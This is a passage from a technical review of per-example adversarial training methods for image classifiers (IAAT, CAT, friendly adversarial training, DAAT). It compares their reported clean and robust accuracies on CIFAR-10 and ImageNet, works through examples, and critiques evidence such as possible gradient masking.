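(Balaji and colleagues give the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 WideResNet as 91.34% in their main results and 90.67% in two other places, with the same robust accuracy each time.)

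### Where the clean accuracy comes from

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IAAT gains 4.06 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.20 points of robust accuracy. Using a smaller uniform radius also raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, so IAAT should be compared with the networks that Balaji and colleagues trained at fixed radii from 1 to 8. IAAT achieved a better combination of the two accuracies than any of them, which is good evidence that no single radius in that range can match it.

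It is less clear which part of the method is responsible for the clean accuracy. The average radius settled near 11, above the usual 8, so weaker perturbations overall don't explain it. It could come from the images whose radii fell below 8, or from training on unperturbed copies of the misclassified images, which would help even with a uniform radius for the rest. No experiment separated the two.

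ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave a less favourable result. Balaji and colleagues used a uniform radius of 16 as the baseline and for a warm-up of 30 epochs. To save time they chose the radii with a 10-step attack, although the training images came from a 30-step one, and they let no radius fall below 4. The tests used 1,000-step PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, an easier test than the one on CIFAR-10. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

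| Training | Clean | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 16 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

IAAT is more than ten points ahead at radius 4 and 13 points behind at radius 16. Two deeper networks lost a similar amount at radius 16, falling from 39.08% to 23.91% and from 40.40% to 27.85%. A network trained at a smaller uniform radius would probably show the same pattern. Balaji and colleagues did not train one on ImageNet, so the benefit of separate radii there is unproven.

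### Customized adversarial training

CAT's stated target is the boundary itself. Cheng and colleagues define an image's radius as its boundary distance d(x). Finding it exactly would take too long, so CAT starts every radius at zero and raises it by a step η until an attack succeeds:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \min(e+\eta,\;\varepsilon_{\max}) & \text{if PGD at radius } e+\eta \text{ fails} \\ e & \text{if it succeeds} \end{cases}$$

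The network trains on the result of this same attack, whether or not it succeeded, so CAT needs about as much computation as standard adversarial training. Because successful attacks are included, CAT, unlike IAAT, regularly trains on images slightly past the boundary. The step is 0.005 of the pixel range, or about 1.3 in units of 1/255, and the cap ε_max is 8 in the same units. An image's radius can therefore grow from zero to the cap after seven failed attacks.

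Under this rule a radius can never fall. If the boundary later moves closer to an image, CAT still attacks that image at the old radius plus a step. With a cap of 8, CAT gives vulnerable images a smaller radius than standard training does, but for secure images it exceeds the standard radius by at most one small step.

Cheng and colleagues changed the rule in their 2022 version so that a successful attack on an image resets its radius to zero, and the radius then starts growing again. They say the reset encourages the network to become more robust around such images.

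CAT's second component is the label. Standard training asks the network to give the correct class a probability of 1, however strong the perturbation. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is wrong for an image that sits on the boundary between two classes, where a perfect network would give each class one half. They soften the label in proportion to the radius:

$$\tilde{y} = (1 - c\,e)\,y + c\,e\,u, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1)$$

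Here y is the usual label, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and u is a set of class probabilities drawn uniformly at random. The constant c is 10, and e is a fraction of the pixel range. At a radius of 8/255, u has a weight of 0.31, and with ten classes the correct class gets a probability of about 0.72 on average.

The formula doesn't quite follow from the argument, because it softens the label according to the size of the perturbation rather than closeness to the boundary. The random part of the label has a weight of 0.20 for the vulnerable example, which is at its boundary at radius 5, and 0.31 for the secure example, which is still well inside its own region at radius 8. The image with the clearer answer therefore gets the softer label. The 2022 reset widens the mismatch. A successful attack sets the radius to zero before CAT computes the label for the weight update, so an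 image that has just crossed the boundary trains with a label of exactly 1 for the correct class.

Softened labels bring a further difficulty, which Cheng and colleagues noticed themselves. Networks trained with them tend to hold up better against PGD than against the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, which replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between logits. They therefore offer a second version of CAT with a mixed loss:

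$$L_{\text{mix}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\,\tilde{y}\big) + \max\{\,m(x'),\;-\kappa\,\}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, m is the score difference, and κ is 10. The added term decreases as the true class's lead grows, until the lead reaches 10 logits. It also overrides the softened label. As the true-class logit rises, the cross-entropy changes at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the label's probability, which is always less than 1, while the added term falls at a rate of 1. The total loss therefore keeps falling until the lead reaches 10, where the true class has a probability above 99.9%.

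### Both rules on the running example

This illustration sets γ = η = 1, leaves out IAAT's smoothing, and counts a tie between two classes as a correct answer. It also keeps the two curves fixed, so the boundary stays at radius 5 for the vulnerable example and 15 for the secure one.

IAAT starts both examples at the warm-up radius of 8. For the vulnerable example, PGD succeeds at 9 and at 8, so the radius drops to 7, then to 6 and to 5. It stays at 5 because PGD succeeds at 6 but only ties at 5. The secure example's radius grows by one unit per epoch and reaches 15 after seven epochs. It stays there because PGD succeeds at 16.

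CAT starts each example's stored radius at zero. Its attacks on the vulnerable example fail at radii 1 to 5 and succeed at 6. Under the original rule, the stored radius then stays at 5, and training uses radius 6 in every later epoch. Without a cap, the secure example's stored radius would settle at 15, with training at 16. The cap limits the stored radius to 8, but the printed algorithm applies it after the attack, so training continues at 9.

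| Rule | Vulnerable: training radius | Vulnerable: score difference | Secure: training radius | Secure: score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, radius 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 8 | −1.4 |
| IAAT | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| CAT, original rule, no cap | 6 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.2 |
| CAT, original rule, cap of 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 9 | −1.2 |
| CAT, 2022 rule, cap of 8 | repeats 1 to 6 | −0.8 to 0.2 | 9 | −1.2 |

CAT's crossing margin of 0.2 depends on the step size and on how fast the score difference rises beyond the boundary. If the difference rose twice as fast, the same step would produce a margin of 0.4. A later method avoids this dependence by using the crossing margin to update the stored radius.

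With IAAT's actual settings, the vulnerable example's radius would take 16 epochs to fall to 4.96. The secure example's radius would stop growing after 27 epochs, at about 13.1, because an attack with a radius 1.9 units larger would succeed.

The boundary also moves in real training. If its distance from the vulnerable example fell from 5 to 3, IAAT would lower the stored radius over two epochs. CAT's original rule would keep the stored radius at 5 and train at 6, twice the new distance.

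### How much of CAT's result to believe

Cheng and colleagues reported very large gains. They put the results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 73% accuracy under PGD and 71% under C&W, with 93.48% clean accuracy. These figures come from two different networks:

| Version of CAT | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| Mixed loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

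The best earlier method in the comparison scored 58.56% under PGD. The figures for other methods come from their original papers, which used different tests. For instance, the 47.18% listed for MMA is its accuracy against the full set of direct and transfer attacks, a much harder test than PGD-20.

The 2022 version reports the same results for the mixed-loss network, to two decimal places, even though its rule for a successful attack is different. At most one of the two published rules could have produced these results.

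The 2022 results on a VGG-16 are more informative. With 100 attack steps, CAT scored 75.54% under PGD but 51.81% under C&W, whereas standard training and TRADES each scored slightly higher under C&W than under PGD. Using 1,000 steps and 20 random restarts lowered CAT's PGD score only to 75.17%. PGD therefore missed perturbations that changed the network's answer for at least 23% of the test images. Changing the loss exposed these failures, while adding steps and restarts exposed few of them. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, and CAT's robustness later fell sharply under AutoAttack.

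Cheng and colleagues checked for masking with perturbations computed on ordinary networks, but these are weak attacks on any adversarially trained network. They lowered the accuracy of a wide network with standard adversarial training only from 87.30% on clean images to 85.84%, so CAT's good score on the same test (88.66%) is little evidence against masking.

An experiment with parts of the method removed helps to locate the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained the VGG-16 with each component alone and tested it under PGD at radius 8:

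| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, radius 8 | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Softened labels only | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Per-example radii only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| Both (CAT) | 84.22% | 75.54% |

The CAT paper concludes that per-example radii and softened labels need to be used together. But the combined gain of 39 points appears under the one attack that had proved unreliable on this network, and the table has no C&W scores for either component alone. The third row, which uses only per-example radii, looks much more like IAAT's results, with a large gain in clean accuracy and a small change in robustness. Per-example radii alone thus seem to have a similar effect in both methods, and CAT's very high scores depend on adding softened labels.

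Another argument for CAT is theoretical and uses a bound on test error for networks that make no errors on the training images. The bound grows with the average of 1/m_F over these images, where m_F is the smallest combined change to the input and the output probabilities that causes an error. Images with very small m_F dominate this average, and Cheng and colleagues argue that a large uniform radius sacrifices those images. The bound gives a reason to increase the smallest values of m_F, but it does not show that training at a smaller radius increases them.

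### Hard training images and overfitting

Using a smaller radius for some images might help counter a known weakness of adversarial training. Late in training, the robust error keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on the test images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced this overfitting to the training images that are hardest to fit.

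One study ranked images by difficulty, measured as their loss under attack averaged over all epochs. The ranking hardly changed with the network's architecture or the length of training. Many of the hardest images look unusual for their class, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. This gives some support to the idea that vulnerability can come from the image itself, but it isn't conclusive, because an image can be hard for every network and still be clear to a person.

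Liu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 with PGD at radius 8 on 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using either the easiest, the hardest or a random selection, with equal numbers from each class. Robust accuracy on the test set declined late in training with the random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images it stayed close to chance throughout, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser helped.

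This result depended heavily on the radius. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 images, equivalent to a radius of zero, still produced a useful network. As Liu and colleagues raised the radius through 2, 4 and 6, the decline on the test set steadily worsened for the random and the hardest images. This is the most direct support in their work for giving hard images a smaller radius.

They also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A smaller constant guarantees more stable predictions. The estimates are in units of 10,000:

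| Training images | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random 10,000 | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times as large as for the easiest at radius 2, and 39 times as large at radius 8. These estimates are upper bounds that can be far above the true constant, so the table shows a trend but doesn't measure robustness.

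For a simple linear classifier, Liu and colleagues could calculate the effect. They assumed two classes made up of several groups of points with the same random spread. In group k, which makes up a share p_k of the data, the centre of each class lies at distance r_k from the midpoint between the classes, so a smaller r_k means a harder group. If the classifier trains only on group l, its test error under perturbations of size ε in the ℓ2 norm is:

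$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The function g measures how well the learned direction matches the true direction between the classes, and increases with r_l. Training on a harder group therefore gives a less accurate direction and a higher error on every group. Liu and colleagues also prove that the gap between training on hard and easy groups widens as ε grows, provided the training points remain separable at that perturbation size.

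When trained on all 50,000 images, the network reduced its loss on the easy images first. Later, the loss on the hard images fell fastest, and the robust test error rose at the same time. The timing fits the paper's explanation, but the late phase also used a lower learning rate, which could contribute.

Liu and colleagues then ran IAAT for 200 epochs. Easier images received larger radii, with a correlation of 0.884, and the late rise in test error mostly disappeared. They conclude that IAAT works by keeping the network from fitting the hard images. Hard images did receive smaller radii in the run where overfitting fell, but IAAT also enlarges the radii of easy images and leaves misclassified images unperturbed, and either change might reduce overfitting too.

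Experiments that directly reduced the influence of hard images provide better evidence of a causal effect. Liu and colleagues took a fast form of adversarial training and weighted each image by the probability that the network gave its correct class under attack, so hard images counted for less. On a wide network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15%, compared with a published 44.48% for the unweighted method. When they fine-tuned another wide network on extra data for five epochs, the same weighting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%. The gains are small, but AutoAttack is a strong test. However, they came from changing the weights, and no experiment lowered only the radii of hard images.

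Lowering an example's radius has an effect similar to lowering its weight. In the running example, the vulnerable image has a loss of 1.04 at radius 8 and 0.69 at radius 5, so it influences the model updates less but still contributes to them. Removing hard images altogether seems to go too far. When Liu and colleagues trained on the easiest 10,000 images and then added harder ones in steps, test robustness kept improving as long as training stopped before overfitting began.

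## Stopping the attack early

IAAT and CAT store a radius for each training image and carry it from one epoch to the next. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stores nothing and gives every image the same maximum radius. It checks the network's prediction before each PGD step and ends the attack at or soon after the first misclassification. An image that the network misclassifies early therefore gets a weaker perturbation than the radius allows, while an image that it keeps classifying correctly gets the full attack.

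Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed FAT in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed TRADES.) *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces the basic trick back to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition.

### The objective and the algorithm

Standard adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. FAT's formal objective looks for the lowest loss among perturbations that fool the network by a sufficient amount:

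$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_k L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

The constraint compares the loss for the true label with the loss for the class the network currently predicts. With cross-entropy, the difference between these losses equals the difference between the two logits, so the left side of the constraint is the crossing margin. The threshold ρ is a lower bound on that margin, whereas margin-bounded methods use the threshold as an upper bound and look for the strongest perturbation that satisfies it. Because FAT minimises the loss, its ideal example normally has a margin equal to ρ. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that measures the margin in probabilities, which usually selects a different example.

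If no perturbation within the radius satisfies the constraint, FAT uses the highest-loss perturbation, as standard training does.

FAT approximates the objective with an algorithm called PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps after the network first misclassifies the image. The attack starts at the clean image. If τ is 0, it stops at the first misclassification, so an image that the network already misclassifies stays unperturbed, as in MMA and IAAT. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD.

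In the running example, PGD uses a step size of 2 and no random start. With a maximum radius of 8, it moves the vulnerable example through r = 2 and r = 4, where the model's answer is still correct, to r = 6, where the answer is first wrong. PGD stops there if τ = 0 and at r = 8 if τ = 1. The model's answer on the secure example stays correct throughout the attack at this maximum radius. The table also shows a maximum radius of 16.

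| Maximum radius | Attack | Vulnerable: radius reached | Vulnerable: score difference | Secure: radius reached | Secure: score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | τ = 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 8 | −1.4 |
| 8 | τ = 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 8 | −1.4 |
| 16 | τ = 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 16 | τ = 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 16 | Ordinary PGD | 16 | 2.2 | 16 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but the approximation is loose because it substitutes a distance between images for a difference between scores. As with CAT, the crossing margin that a step adds depends on how fast the score difference rises. How far past the boundary the first wrong answer falls is also unpredictable. If the vulnerable example's boundary were at 4.1 instead of 5, PGD would still stop at 6, and the margin would be 0.38 instead of 0.2. Setting τ = 0 corresponds to a floor of zero,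 though the objective requires ρ to be positive. The algorithm never calculates the crossing margin, as *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) also notes, so in practice FAT is a boundary-crossing method.

### Cross-over mixture

Zhang and colleagues argue for stopping the attack early because of a problem they call *cross-over mixture*. In their two-class illustration, ten steps of PGD move some points far across the decision boundary, in among clean points of the other class. The network then has to give different labels to points that are close together. They argue that this makes training very difficult and can "kill" it.

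They acknowledged that the mixing might not show up among the images themselves, so they looked for it in the network's internal layers. They trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, then recorded the outputs of its seventh layer and reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. Clean images formed two separate groups. Images perturbed by PGD-20 were heavily mixed, while those from PGD-20 with τ = 0 were mostly separate. The pattern was the same in neighbouring layers, with a second plotting method, and in a wide network trained on all ten classes.

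The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the networks seem to have trained only on clean images before the attack. Such networks have almost no resistance to PGD, so a full attack pushes their internal outputs deep into the wrong class, as expected. The plots don't show whether this still happens during adversarial training. Mixing inside the network is also less serious than a true overlap between the two classes' neighbourhoods, because training can change the internal layers to separate the mixed images.

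Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, make a related argument about perturbations that change an image's true class. They use a hypothetical perfect classifier to split the adversarial loss into two parts, one for perturbed images that keep their original class and one for those that don't. Training on the original label in the second case effectively adds a wrong label to the data. FAT may avoid some of these cases, but like the earlier methods it relies on the network's decision boundary rather than the true one.

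### What the bound on adversarial risk justifies

Zhang and colleagues support the objective with an upper bound on the *adversarial risk*, the probability that some perturbation within the radius causes an error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

$$\ell^* = \begin{cases} \min \ell(f(X'),Y) + \rho & \text{if } f(X') \ne Y \\ \max \ell(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X') = Y \end{cases}$$

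The first case applies when a perturbation within the radius fools the network, and the second when none does. The loss ℓ must be at least 1 on every wrong answer, so an image with a fooling perturbation adds at least 1 to the second term, even if that term uses the one with the lowest loss. This is enough to prove the bound. When ρ is small, the bound is tighter than the one that uses the highest loss.

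A tighter bound is not necessarily a better training target, though. With two classes and the cross-entropy rescaled to equal 1 at the boundary, the lowest-loss wrong answer for a vulnerable image lies at the boundary, so the image adds 1 + ρ to the second term whether its boundary distance is 1 or 7. Pushing the boundary outward doesn't reduce the bound until the boundary passes the radius. The bound essentially counts vulnerable images, and it gives no reason to expect that training on weak perturbations will reduce their number. It also assumes that the search finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists, which PGD can't guarantee.

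MMA's argument for training at the nearest boundary point better supports stopping the attack early. With τ = 0, FAT trains near the decision boundary, though PGD may not reach the boundary at its nearest point.

### Choosing τ, and the computation saved

Zhang and colleagues trained the eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 at radius 8 with every τ from 0 to 10, repeating each setting five times. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew. Robust accuracy under PGD and the C&W attack rose until about τ = 2 and then levelled off, so they recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3.

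Part of that plateau follows from the step size, which was about 1.8. Five steps in a constant direction cover the whole distance from the clean image to the maximum radius of 8, so raising τ above 4 can hardly enlarge a perturbation.

Stopping early also saves computation, since each PGD step needs a backward pass through the network to find the gradient. Standard adversarial training with ten steps uses ten passes per image. FAT uses fewer on average, and smaller values of τ save more. The saving shrinks during training because the attack needs more steps to fool a stronger network. The average number of passes rose noticeably at epochs 60 and 90, when lowering the learning rate made the network more robust.

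### Larger training radii

If cross-over mixture causes training to fail at large radii, FAT should tolerate them better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from about 8 to 38. Standard adversarial training gained a little robustness as the radius grew, but broke down above about 15. FAT had higher clean accuracy at every radius, by a margin that grew with the radius, and it maintained its PGD accuracy at radii where standard training failed. With τ = 3, FAT also began to lose accuracy above a radius of about 23. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs.

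These experiments support the mixture argument better than the plots do because they link a longer attack to failed training, but they don't show that each image needs its own stopping point. Ding and colleagues had restored clean accuracy in standard training at radius 24 just by gradually raising the radius shared by all images.

At the largest training radii, above about 19, accuracy under C&W fell for both standard training and FAT, while FAT's PGD accuracy could still rise. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two attacks follow different gradients, so training on more PGD examples mainly improves resistance to PGD. But an attacker can choose either attack, so higher accuracy under PGD alone is not a real gain in robustness.

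### Results on wide networks

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues raised τ from 0 during training. They applied FAT to standard training, TRADES and MART, a loss related to TRADES that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. The test radius was about 8 throughout. The standard and TRADES rows come from earlier papers, and the MART row comes from a new test of the released MART network.

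| Network | Method | Training radius | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10 | Standard | 8 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| | FAT | 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| | FAT | 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, weight 6 | 8 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| | FAT for TRADES | 8 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| | FAT for TRADES | 16 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
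| WideResNet-34-10 | MART | 8 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| | FAT for MART | 8 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| | FAT for MART | 16 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At training radius 8, FAT raises clean accuracy by about two to three points and leaves PGD accuracy nearly unchanged. Doubling the radius removes most of the clean gain but raises PGD accuracy. Under C&W, neither FAT version of TRADES improves on the original TRADES, and both FAT versions of MART are worse than the original MART.

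The four-point gain over standard training at radius 16 is the most impressive figure, but its baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary PGD and reached 56.60% accuracy under PGD-10 and 86.07% clean accuracy. They also found that a small change in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could move robust accuracy by more than seven points. A four-point gain over another paper's figure could therefore come from differences in training settings.

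Huang and colleagues independently tested the TRADES version of FAT, using the official code on a smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18. FAT raised clean accuracy from 82.8% to 85.1% but slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 52.8% to 52.1% under PGD-20 and from 50.9% to 50.4% under C&W.

The results of Zhang and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images. The highest clean accuracy among these wide networks was 89.94%, for FAT with TRADES at a weight of 1, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reached 95.2% on a wide network with ordinary training.

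### FAT as a curriculum

A *curriculum* in machine learning starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as training proceeds. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to attacks by varying the number of PGD steps. Training starts on clean images and adds a step whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. At any given stage, the number of steps is the same for every image.

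This basic curriculum cut training time but did not improve robustness, because the network lost its resistance to the weaker attacks. Cai and colleagues then mixed examples from all the earlier strengths into each batch and rounded each pixel value to four bits before classification. They reported 69.27% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.18% for standard training. In later tests, accuracy was much lower, at 46.06% under PGD-20 and 42.28% under C&W.

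Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, stop PGD separately for each image, but their rule ignores whether the answer is wrong. It measures how much higher the loss could still go within the radius, according to the current gradient g:

$$c(x^t) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^t - x,\; g\rangle$$

The value c is zero when the gradient can no longer improve the attack. PGD stops once c falls below a limit, which shrinks to zero during training. In one experiment, replacing PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness, but strong attacks were still essential in the later stages.

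FAT needs no rule for when to strengthen the attack, because fooling a more robust network automatically takes more steps. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over both earlier methods, but their best results still relied on a schedule that raised τ at epochs chosen in advance.

A gentle start may contribute little at radius 8. When Pang and colleagues raised the radius from 0 to 8 over the first 10 to 20 epochs, a ResNet-18 scored between 48.17% and 48.48% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% without the gradual start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Ignition Phase* that curriculum adversarial training often improved clean accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness over PGD training. A gentle start may matter more at the large radii where standard training fails.

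### Whether the examples are too weak

Training on the weakest successful perturbations, as FAT does, may teach the network too little. An image that barely crosses the boundary may not contain the patterns that a stronger attack would exploit. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* raises this objection to MMA and customized adversarial training, arguing that their examples may be too weak to prepare a network for AutoAttack. The same reasoning applies to FAT with a small τ.

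Zhang and colleagues reply that FAT weakens the attack only on images that PGD can fool, and that the others still get the highest-loss perturbation PGD can find. FAT's examples also grow stronger as the network improves. They further argue that points near the decision boundary are the useful ones for adjusting it, and that pushing examples further past it helped little, since robust accuracy levelled off at small values of τ. They concede that τ = 0 gives less robustness than τ = 1.

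They measured that plateau with PGD and C&W, though, and AutoAttack, a stronger test, gives a different result. Pang and colleagues added FAT's stopping rule to standard adversarial training and kept their other settings fixed. They tried three schedules for raising τ, and the table shows the schedule with the best AutoAttack score for each network.

| Network | Attack in training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
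|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| | Stopped early | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Full PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| | Stopped early | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |

Stopping early lowers accuracy under PGD-10 by less than a point on either network. Under AutoAttack, it lowers accuracy by about two points, and the other two schedules lower it further. This is the best evidence for the objection, because only the stopping rule changed. The loss is modest, and on the ResNet-18 the four-point gain in clean accuracy may well justify it. On the wide network, the gain and the loss are about equal. Pang and colleagues did not test whether a smaller shared radius would give the same trade-off. The network that Zhang and colleagues released does better under AutoAttack, at 53.51%, but its training differed in more than the stopping rule.

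### Failure cases and the position of the boundary

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) question the objection's assumption that a network fails on hard images because it has not learned enough from them. They ran PGD-20 on the CIFAR-10 test images against a ResNet-18 that had undergone standard adversarial training, and measured how far each attack moved the logits. The logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed, whereas in a network trained only on clean images they moved more, as one would expect. Two other datasets and networks showed the same reversal.

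A small change in the scores can be enough to cross a nearby boundary. Suppose one attack raises an image's score difference from −1 to 0.2, and another raises a second image's from −3 to −1. The first attack causes the smaller change, but it is the only one that succeeds, because only it raises the difference above 0. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training has already made the network's scores stable on hard images, perhaps too stable, and that the problem is where the boundary lies. They argue that training for even more stability teaches the network to ignore the perturbation instead of using it to move the boundary.

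This result may not mean that the network has "better learned" the hard images. Their logits may move less under attack only because they were smaller to begin with. Wang and Liu compare raw changes in the logits, so the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Their remedy changes the loss and leaves the strength of the attack alone. It adds a penalty that encourages the logits z to change at a steady rate between the clean image x and the perturbed image x′:

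$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{z(x_\alpha)-z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x')-z(x_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference, and x_α lies a fraction α of the way from x to x′. With the default α = 0.5, the penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint equal the average of the logits at x and x′. Adding the penalty to standard training on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. With TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 47.62% to 47.47%.

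If hard images fail because of where the boundary lies, strengthening the attack on them may not help, which weakens the objection to FAT. But the penalty improved standard training while using full-strength perturbations, so a network can evidently learn something useful from attacks that are not stopped early. Wang and Liu did not test FAT itself.

They did test stronger attacks on every image. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with an extended version of their method and raised the radius from 8 to 10 after the first cut in the learning rate. AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 51.00% to 51.25%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.63% to 79.25%, which is a poor trade-off. This result does not show whether strengthening the attack only on selected images would work better.

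## Correcting the radius from the previous epoch's margin

Unlike the methods described so far, data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT) explicitly limits the crossing margin. In *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), Yang and Xu store a radius for each image, as IAAT and CAT do, but they also measure how far past the boundary the perturbed image lands. They use that distance to set the image's radius for the next epoch.

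The limit is:

$$\max_k c_k(x') - c_y(x') \;\le\; \rho$$

Here x′ is the perturbed image, and the c's are scores from a *calibration network*, a second classifier trained only on clean images. PGD still finds the highest-loss perturbation it can within each image's radius. Because ρ is an upper limit, DAAT is a margin-bounded method.

Finding the largest radius that satisfies the limit would take several attacks per image. DAAT runs one attack at the stored radius e and corrects the radius afterwards:

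$$e_{\text{new}} = \min\Big(\varepsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{s}\,e\Big), \qquad s = \max_k \sigma_k\big(c(x')/\tau\big) - \sigma_y\big(c(x')/\tau\big)$$

Dividing the scores by the temperature τ before the softmax σ converts them to probabilities brings those probabilities closer together, so s is the crossing margin in softened probabilities. The radius halves if s is twice the threshold and grows, up to a maximum of ε = 8, if s is below it. At a higher temperature, the same threshold allows a larger gap between logits. With two classes, ρ = 0.05 allows a gap of about 0.1 at τ = 1 and 0.2 at τ = 2.

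### Why a clean-trained network measures the margin

To protect clean accuracy, Yang and Xu judge each perturbation by a boundary fitted to clean images. They argue that the main network's boundary is poorly suited to this because it shifts during training to accommodate perturbed images. In their supplementary experiments, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 88.31% clean accuracy and 64.14% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when the calibration network measured s, compared with 85.94% and 63.51% when the main network measured its own margin.

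The two networks still share a feature extractor, which the main network trains on perturbed images. The calibration network adds only its own final classifier. Giving it a separate extractor raised clean accuracy to 88.67% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.89% to 48.26%. It also increased the extra training time from about 20 minutes to 120.

Because the limit applies to the calibration network's scores, it doesn't directly cap the main network's crossing margin. The two networks' margins can differ a lot. In one test, PGD-20 perturbations computed on a network with standard adversarial training reduced that network's accuracy to 47.83%, but left an ordinary network with 70.80% accuracy. At least 22.97% of the perturbed test images therefore fooled the adversarially trained network but not the ordinary one. A fully separate calibration network would give such images a margin of zero, so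 their radius would not be reduced.

### The Gaussian model

Yang and Xu illustrate the cost of a fixed radius with two classes of points, each following a normal distribution. The centres are μ and −μ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate linear classifier on clean points is:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

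Without adversarial training, the classifier relies most on directions in which the points spread little. Under adversarial training, the worst perturbation always lies on the surface of the allowed ball. Yang and Xu state that the learned covariance then becomes proportional to the identity matrix, so the classifier treats all directions alike and its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres. Clean accuracy generally falls unless the true spread is also equal in all directions.

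They take this result from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), but the theorem there about robust training is weaker. It has the learned covariance blend with the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

The term 1/λ controls the degree of blending, and the blend moves closer to the identity as ε grows. The identity result comes from a different theorem, about which data distribution would be least vulnerable.

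The difference matters in practice. Suppose the centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variances of 0.25 and 4 in the two directions. These are the accuracies of the three classifiers, where the blend uses 1/λ = 1 and the attack has an ℓ2 radius of 1:

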